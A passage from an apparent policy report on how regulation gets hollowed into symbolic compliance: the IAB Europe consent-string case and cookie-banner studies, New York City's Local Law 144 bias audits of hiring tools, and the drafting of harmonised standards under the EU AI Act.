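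Privacy campaigners began filing complaints about the framework in 2019. The Belgian data protection authority took the lead because IAB Europe has its office in Brussels, and in February 2022 the authority ruled against IAB Europe. It held that the consent string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller, so it shared legal responsibility for how others handled the data. IAB Europe had argued that it merely provided a standard. The authority also found that the framework lacked a valid legal basis and that its banners described the purposes too vaguely for users to know what they were agreeing to. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to submit a plan for making the framework comply with the law.

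IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court referred two questions to the EU Court of Justice. In March 2024, in case C-604/22, the Court answered that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller for recording users' preferences, since it influenced that process for its own purposes and helped decide how the process worked. But IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for what advertisers did with people's data afterwards. The Court did not decide whether the banners obtained valid consent, because the Belgian court had not asked.

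In May 2025, the Brussels Market Court, which hears appeals against Belgian regulators, annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, then decided the case afresh and came to much the same result. IAB Europe remained a joint controller for the consent strings and still had to pay the fine, but the court rejected the wider claim that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising companies' later use of data.

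The authorities rejected the industry's reading on the central points. None of them accepted a properly formatted string as proof of valid consent, so the last step of legal endogeneity did not occur in this case. The earlier steps in Edelman's theory were all present: a broad definition, firms that sold a solution, and a structure that spread across much of the web. Even after those steps, authorities can still reject the structure if somebody brings a complaint and the regulator examines the substance.

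The framework survived. IAB Europe revised it in 2023 so that companies could no longer rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising and content, a real concession. It released a further version in June 2025 that records which companies the banner has disclosed to the user. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) still calls the framework the de facto standard for consent banners in the EU, and notes that it includes "special purposes" for which the consent platform gives users no choice. Websites went on using the framework throughout the almost six years between the first complaints and the appeal ruling. The regulator's refusal to defer protected the meaning of the law but did much less for the people who clicked on banners in the meantime.

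### What changed on websites

In the best recent measurement, Dimova and colleagues used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout, the share offering both an "accept" and a "reject" option rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels. The test is also easier to pass than the one Nouwens and colleagues used, because it ignores other faults such as pre-ticked boxes.

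Little of this improvement can safely be credited to the case against IAB Europe. Growth was fastest in 2022 and from December 2023 to September 2024, periods that include the Belgian decision and the EU Court's ruling. But the case was about legal grounds, disclosure and responsibility, not the reject buttons that the study counted. In Belgium, 31% of banners had a reject option in 2024, close to the average across countries.

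The French regulator, CNIL, probably had a larger effect. At the end of 2021 it penalised Google and Meta because their banners did not make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. By March 2022, 16% more French websites had a compliant banner, and a further 22% had one by September, after Google had announced a new design. Dimova and colleagues saw no comparable jump after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. In France, at least, the regulator's advice seems to have had little visible effect until it penalised well-known companies.

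The pattern is less consistent across countries. The share of banners with a reject option correlated moderately with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42) and more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (r = 0.62). Neither correlation establishes causation, since a country that takes privacy seriously may have both stricter regulators and more careful website owners. In Slovakia, 43% of banners had a reject option despite no recorded cases or guidance, perhaps because its websites followed changes made elsewhere. One of the study's authors works at CNIL, a regulator, which could influence how much credit the study gives regulators, although an automated tool produced the counts.

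Regulators also added to the confusion. Some disagreed about whether "accept" and "reject" had to appear on the same page of the banner, and the Italian authority's guidance seemed to discourage treating the two equally. A website owner who operated in several countries could receive conflicting advice from regulators alone.

Consent platforms could change thousands of websites at once by altering their defaults or no longer supporting illegal designs, so Nouwens and colleagues had suggested that regulators focus on these firms. Dimova and colleagues found no sign that the platforms used this power. In 2024, 55% of the banners supplied by Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 49% for OneTrust, 13% for Cookies Consent and 27% for websites without a platform. These differences may partly reflect which website owners choose which product. Reject options became more common at a similar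 pace on sites with and without a platform, which suggests that website owners drove the change.

A campaign by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, supports this interpretation. In May 2021 it challenged 500 websites over consent banners made with OneTrust's software, and 42% of them had fixed the faults by August. The software had apparently allowed lawful banners all along, and the owners switched to them after noyb complained. Regulators also usually pursue the website owner rather than the platform, so the firm that designed the banner has less to lose than its client.

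A banner can look lawful and still not stop data collection, however. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* cites research in which many sites kept collecting data after visitors refused. On those sites the reject button is itself a symbolic structure, and a regulator who checks only that the button exists will miss the violation. *SoK* (2023), a review of 270 computer science papers by Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, reports a similar problem with the GDPR's right of access, which requires companies to give people a copy of their data on request. Some companies have built online dashboards for this purpose, but none of the ten that researchers examined fully complied.

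## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Groves and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Auditing Work* as the first law to create a system of third-party audits for AI. The AI Act will treat much of the same software as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk software apply only from December 2027. In New York, researchers have already read the audits and interviewed auditors.

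### Who must do what

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The tool's vendor has no duty under the law, mainly because the city has little power over software firms based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit and share it with its customers. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, does not approve auditors, according to its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An auditor must be impartial, must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

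Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how often the tool selected them, and the number of people it assessed whose sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use such a tool and what the tool assesses. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

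Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. The statute applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore exempt, even though a competitor using the same software may be covered. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and report that most companies considered their tools exempt.

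### How bias became a ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The DCWP's rule turned this into a calculation. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, then divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women.

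These calculations are a minimum, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every audit covered only the groups the law required. A tool could therefore reject most older or disabled applicants without the audit showing it. Much of this narrowing was already in the statute and the rule before any company hired an auditor.

Neither the statute nor its implementing rule sets a minimum impact ratio. Employers, auditors and researchers usually borrow the four-fifths rule from federal employment law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. A California advisory committee devised it in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Critics cited by Groves and colleagues call the four-fifths rule a bureaucratic compromise with no empirical basis.

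Meeting the four-fifths rule does not make a tool lawful. Under the federal guidelines, a smaller gap can still indicate disparate impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A tool with perfect ratios for race and sex might discriminate by age, and an employer might still reject an applicant because of her race. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove a violation either, because the employer can try to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business.

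Federal agencies have also become less willing to bring such cases. President Trump told them in April 2025 to give disparate impact low priority. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing disparate impact liability contradicts Title VII. Applicants can still sue, and state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

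Local Law 144 itself does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. In one of the sample audits in the DCWP's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that posted those figures and sent the required notices would comply fully with the law and could keep using the tool. The AI Act is at least designed to make providers test against thresholds they set themselves.

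### A worked example

Another sample audit in DCWP's rule, also with invented figures, concerns a tool that screens CVs. It selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 black applicants (43.6%). White applicants had the highest rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for black applicants is:

43.6% ÷ 51.7% = 0.84

This meets the four-fifths rule. But if the tool favoured neither group, a gap this wide between groups of this size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A lawyer for the applicants could use that as evidence of bias.

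A note under the sample tables adds that the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and that the calculations leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues devised a way to show how much such people could matter. Their method takes one group at a time and assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to it, while the other groups' selection rates stay the same. At one extreme the tool rejected all of these people, and at the other it selected them all. If *a* is the number of known applicants in the group, *s* the number of them selected and *x* the number of people with missing data, the group's selection rate lies between these bounds:

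*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

If all 250 lack a recorded race, the bounds on the selection rate for black applicants are 170 ÷ 640, or 26.6%, and 420 ÷ 640, or 65.6%. Dividing each by the white rate of 51.7% gives impact ratios of 0.51 and 1.27. A ratio above 1 would mean that black applicants were selected at a higher rate than white applicants. The published figure of 0.84 therefore does not show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

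Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are very unlikely to all belong to one group, but the ratio can fall below 0.8 under much milder assumptions. If just 22 of the 250 were black and the tool rejected all 22, the ratio would fall to 0.798. Black applicants make up about 15% of those whose race is known, so we would expect about 38 of the 250 to be black if all groups withheld their race equally often. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77.

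An auditor could narrow this range if they knew how many of the 250 the tool had selected, but the rule requires only that the audit state that there were 250. Auditors also may not use software to guess the missing race or sex data, because the DCWP bars inferred data from the audits.

### How few employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it may not represent employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

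The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but an outsider cannot tell whether these employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have hidden the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that the council may not have intended.

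Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that some employers they audited used tools covered by the law but declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues suggest a plausible motive, which is that a posted audit with low ratios could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The damages might far exceed the fine for posting nothing, which they put at no more than $547,500 a year. Lawyers may therefore advise clients that not posting is safer.

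The published figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors said in the interviews that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered a larger set of audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%. Still, the later result shows that many employers published some unfavourable numbers.

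### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditing firms. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the counts.

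Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. The source was unclear for the rest. Some of the test data had little or no connection to the tool. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a standard Python function that generates random numbers. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups however the tool treats real people, so such an audit can hardly detect bias. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

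Audits of real applicants had a different weakness, which was missing data. In 83% of all the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the people assessed, and in several, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever an audit gave the number missing. On the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming instead that the people with missing data were distributed across groups like everyone else, the figure was 28%. Both percentages show how often missing data made it impossible to rule out a failure of the four-fifths rule, and neither estimates how many tools fail it.

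The rule also lets auditors pool records from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide discrimination completely. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants for engineering jobs, and does the reverse for warehouse jobs. The impact ratio is 0.67 for each job, with black applicants disadvantaged in engineering and white applicants in warehouse work, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

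Pooling probably also explains why audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers seem to repeat some of the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue. This can be lawful, but a job seeker reading JetBlue's audit cannot tell how much of it concerns JetBlue.

A similar problem affects tools that score applicants. For these tools, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth uses a much higher cut-off, and two groups can have equal shares above the median while one of them is almost absent from the top tenth.

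Despite these gaps, some auditors gave verdicts. One declared that tools had "passed", including in audits where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. Another audit, based only on test data, marked every result green for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Local Law 144 sets no passing standard, so the firms supplied their own, which an applicant could easily mistake for the city's.

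### The auditors' own view

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, after sending 42 invitations. Some firms that had published audits did not agree to take part, so the interviews may overrepresent auditors willing to criticise the system.

The auditors who did talk said they had little leverage. The law requires the employer to obtain an audit, but the vendor often holds the data, and auditors struggled to get what they needed from either. Their official task ends with the table of ratios. Some saw their role as helping clients to reduce discrimination, but because the law does not require clients to fix anything, they had to sell that help separately, as advice on governance or model design. They also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some worried that the law's loose wording would let less scrupulous firms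 pick favourable data, a risk that the random test scores make plausible.

Some firms that conduct these audits have proposed stricter requirements. They have a commercial interest in doing so because more demanding audits cost more. Careful auditors also have good reason to want a minimum standard if rivals can offer the same certificate for less work.

### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The fullest summary, Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, comes from DCI Consulting, which had produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies whose audits researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already located, and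 it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The city has not fully investigated these potential violations.

The agency otherwise waited for complaints, and few reached it. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report a hiring tool, and 75% of their calls were misdirected, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Most applicants would have had nothing to report anyway, because they cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

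A few months earlier, the head of the DCWP had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office, which it had barely used. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints.

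Since January 2026 the DCWP has been under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026). But no fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public, so the tougher approach has yet to show results here.

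The DCWP came close to legal deference in its review of the 32 companies, because it accepted nearly all the posted audits without applying its own procedures for checking them. But it accepted them only as proof that an audit took place. The DCWP states in its published guidance that discrimination law applies whatever the audit found, so it conceded less than judges did when they inferred fair treatment from an employer's grievance procedure. Employers who paid for audits and withheld them evidently did not expect the documents to protect them in court.

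### Rule, regulator or auditor

A narrow rule, weak enforcement and auditors' own choices all contributed to these results, and they call for different remedies. The narrow rule probably contributed the most. An employer could comply fully while publishing a pooled audit with much of the data missing, then keep using a tool that selected one group a third as often as another. Gerchick and colleagues traced only a small part of the problems they found to outright violations. More inspectors would not fix problems that the rule permits, and they would also have trouble with employers who had arranged their hiring to fall outside the rule's definition.

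Enforcement matters more for duties that are clear and easy to check. For example, employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86% of the audits. The law also requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use, but they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and some audits may have been hard to find, but an agency with the power to ask could have found out by writing to the employers. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it.

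The auditors' share of the responsibility is smaller but harder to excuse. The DCWP deliberately set no standards for test data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". Other auditors working under the same rule used real applicants' records, so no firm had to generate scores at random or declare that a tool had passed without knowing the race or sex of most of the people assessed.

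## The technical standards that give the AI Act's duties their content

In New York, a city department wrote the formula for the bias audit. Under the AI Act, comparable work falls mainly to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies from 34 European countries. Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into laws on products such as toys and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act's requirements protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a committee used to technical questions now has to consider how much risk of discrimination a hiring tool may carry.

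### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, which lists the legal requirements the standard should cover. The Commission sent its first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society apply to join it through their national standards body. A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and the national members then vote on it.

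The Commission assesses the final text of the standard and, if it is satisfactory, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act.

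According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. If a regulator doubts that a provider manages its risks properly, the provider can point to a cited standard, and the regulator must show what is wrong. Without such a standard, the provider has to demonstrate that it satisfies Article 9.

Legislators built deference to standards into the Act, but the Commission examines each standard before citing it. That safeguard was missing when American judges deferred to grievance procedures. The Commission examines the text once, on behalf of everyone, and does not check whether companies that follow it produce safer systems. Nobody could check that yet for duties that start in December 2027.

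An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system falls short of the Act even though the provider followed the standard. Article 82 also lets an authority demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If the standard itself is at fault, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

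Article 41 also allows the Commission to bypass the standards bodies by adopting common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption. As adopted in 2024, the Act permits this when, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do too little to address fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to adopt common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

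Harmonised standards are voluntary. But a provider that does not follow them gives up the presumption of conformity and has to persuade the authorities itself that it complies, so most providers will probably treat a cited standard as the ordinary meaning of the Act.

### One cited standard and many late drafts

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that they announced measures on 30 October to speed up the work.

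The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes how the Commission then proposed that the high-risk duties begin only once standards and other support tools were in place. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again and legislators do not postpone the duties a second time, the duties will start in December 2027 and providers will have to interpret the Act without a standard.

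So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route to citation in the Official Journal. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. The Parliament's briefing says that the standard was "published in October 2026", which matches the date of the citation, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced its publication on 30 July.

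A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited, not when it is published. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release from the UK's standards body, described EN 18286 as providing that presumption on 23 July, almost twelve weeks before it did. The mistake harmed nobody, since the duties do not apply yet, but it is a small documented case of an intermediary promising a legal benefit that the regulator had not yet granted.

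EN 18286 provides a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so the first part of the AI Act to have a cited standard concerns how a company organises itself. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its product is accurate or that its training data are sound.

As of 21 October 2026, every other standard for high-risk systems was still in development, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The draft on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has been in enquiry since 28 May, and the cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), since 7 May. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Providers of these models can use a code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

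The draft on risk management also reached the enquiry stage on 7 May, about fifteen months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue. *AI Risk Management*, the catalogue entry, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in three months. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited by about the start of July 2027, five months before the duties begin. That leaves providers little time to rebuild a development process, although careful ones can already work from the draft.

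### Article 9 on its way to the provider's files

Article 9 of the Act has ten paragraphs. The corresponding draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, has 71 pages, including about 15 of definitions and about 30 of requirements and guidance. The table lists the main duties in Article 9, the matching parts of the draft, and the documents that a hypothetical software firm selling banks a tool for ranking CVs would probably produce.

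| Article 9 | Draft standard | Documents for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Analyse the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, the system's risk-related characteristics and hazards | Risk analysis, covering for example how career breaks affect women's scores |
| Estimate and evaluate the risks | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, then evaluate the risk | Risk estimates with reasons |
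| Take measures so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" | Set a policy and objective criteria for acceptability; evaluate each remaining risk and the overall risk | Policy, criteria and a record of the judgment |
| Reduce risks through design where technically feasible, then add safeguards and inform deployers | Apply a hierarchy of risk control; verify the measures | List of measures and verification records |
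| Test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand | Plan the tests, monitor them and report on them | Test plan and test reports |
| Keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life | Collect and review information before and after sale, and act on it | Review notes and an updated risk management file |

The draft makes the order of work much more precise. For example, it distinguishes a hazard from a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. For the CV tool, the hazard might be training data in which most successful applicants were men. In the risk scenario, the tool learns to mark down career breaks. The hazardous situation arises when a bank uses the ranking to choose whom to interview, and the harm occurs when the bank passes over a qualified woman. An engineer who works through this chain can find several places to intervene that Article 9 does not identify.

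The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Waldman's interviewees described privacy programmes that had turned into protection against fines and lawsuits. A provider that filled its risk file with concerns of that kind would not be following this standard. The Commission has already refused to accept the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense. On paper, the drafters and the Commission have both resisted managerialization.

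The draft turns the words "judged to be acceptable" into a procedure. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Our software firm might require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men in its test data. A competitor might require 0.9, and test for age and ethnic origin as well. Both could set their criteria in advance, run the tests and record a pass. Such criteria can be objective in that anyone can measure whether a system meets them, but the provider still chooses the threshold.

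Providers have to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account when they make that choice. This limits a firm that would accept far more risk than its competitors. Fraser and Bello y Villarino described how competitors' habits can become the legal norm in the certification of medical devices, and by analogy the same could happen here. If most vendors of hiring tools settled on 0.8, a regulator might find it hard to ask for more, even though no authority or committee had decided that 0.8 was enough.

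This method is harder to apply to fundamental rights than to injuries. A manufacturer can estimate how often a machine will crush a hand and how bad the injury will be. It is much harder to judge how severe an unfair ranking is, or whether one person's loss can be weighed against a bank's convenience. The draft addresses such questions in an annex on fundamental rights, which includes advice on setting criteria for when interference with those rights is acceptable. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance but contains no requirements.

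The scope of the draft changed during preparation. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, with a revised scope awaiting approval. The newsletter's description of the scope mentions "explicit considerations of the needs for vulnerable people". The scope statement in the May 2026 draft no longer mentions them and adds the sentence about not specifying acceptable levels. The omission may mean little in practice, because a scope statement is only a summary and Article 9 still requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups.

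Leaving the levels open is defensible. In *MARLA*, a paper with a co-author from the Commission's AI Office, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no consensus on what threshold counts as compliance for properties such as bias and robustness, and they expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgment. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because developers, auditors and regulators learn by working out what a requirement means, and that fixing the rules too early would cut this learning short. The four-fifths rule has lasted a long time, which supports their caution.

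Results become hard to compare if every provider translates the law into tests in its own way. Buscemi and colleagues note that assessments will then differ between companies, sectors and countries. A regulator looking at two CV tools would have proper documentation for both but little basis for saying which is safer.

The limits of the presumption may help the regulator. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only as far as a standard covers a requirement, and a standard that names no acceptable level arguably does not cover whether a provider's level is acceptable. On this reading, our firm could rely on the presumption for having a proper process but would still have to defend its choice of 0.8. On the opposite reading, a provider who follows every step has met the whole of Article 9. No authority or court has had to choose between the two readings, and the annex that links the final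 standard to the Act could make one of them much more plausible. The choice matters for legal endogeneity because the second reading would turn a documented procedure into proof that the risk was acceptable.

### Who drafts and who assesses

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who sits on JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reports that of the 143 members the group identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. The same consultancies may later advise clients on how to follow the standards, and the group wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

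The Commission disputes this picture. It cites a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the committee's membership list records only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. Different categories may explain part of the gap, since a self-employed consultant could call herself independent in the questionnaire and still count as a consultant in the campaigners' figures.

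Headcounts are a crude measure of influence. A large company can pay several people to follow every draft for years, while the trade union confederation ETUC receives an average of about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, including AI. Still, other groups hold some of the important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that such groups participate much more in the AI standards than in standards for other product safety laws.

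Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and flag problems early, but they do not draft or vote. The Commission has often relied on outside consultants to assess finished standards for other products, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff, mainly from the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. This review suggests that the Commission does more than approve what it receives.

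The officials' criteria are less reassuring when applied to Article 9. They come from a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed for the outside consultants. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. The risk-management draft has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, and it lets providers choose their own acceptable level of risk. Much of this follows from Article 9, which itself requires a process. Depending on how strict they are, assessors could object to the draft on these grounds or pass it by citing the Act.

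Drafters following the checklist must also avoid interpreting legal requirements. That is a sensible limit on private bodies, but specifying an acceptable level of risk would mean interpreting the Act, which may help to explain why the draft leaves that level open. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's aims. Legislators left acceptability to the standard, but the drafters have left it to the provider, and the Commission has only a limited basis under its rules for sending the question back.

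### Two court rulings on privately written law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it even though a private body wrote it. An Irish builder had sued the supplier of crushed stone after a youth centre in Dublin cracked. A harmonised standard covered the stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked for guidance on what the standard meant. The Court of Justice relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely and check the result.

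The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of adequate quality under contract law. The case concerned building products, but by analogy a bank suing the vendor of a faulty CV tool would not automatically lose just because the vendor had followed a standard. The presumption mainly affects the vendor's dealings with regulators.

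In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled for the groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards formed part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards after citing them, and these should now include EN 18286.

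It does not accept that the ruling covers drafts, minutes or lists of participants, since a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not said whether the public interest might also extend to documents from the drafting process. The public enquiry offers some access in the meantime. The German enquiry on the risk-management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the draft for sale from €173.40.

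Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. She also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her finding concerns the review procedure, which only one of the standards had completed at the time.

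The complainants wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is probably true. The problem is that many of the people best able to write the standards work for the companies that will have to meet them.

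### The case for standards and the case against

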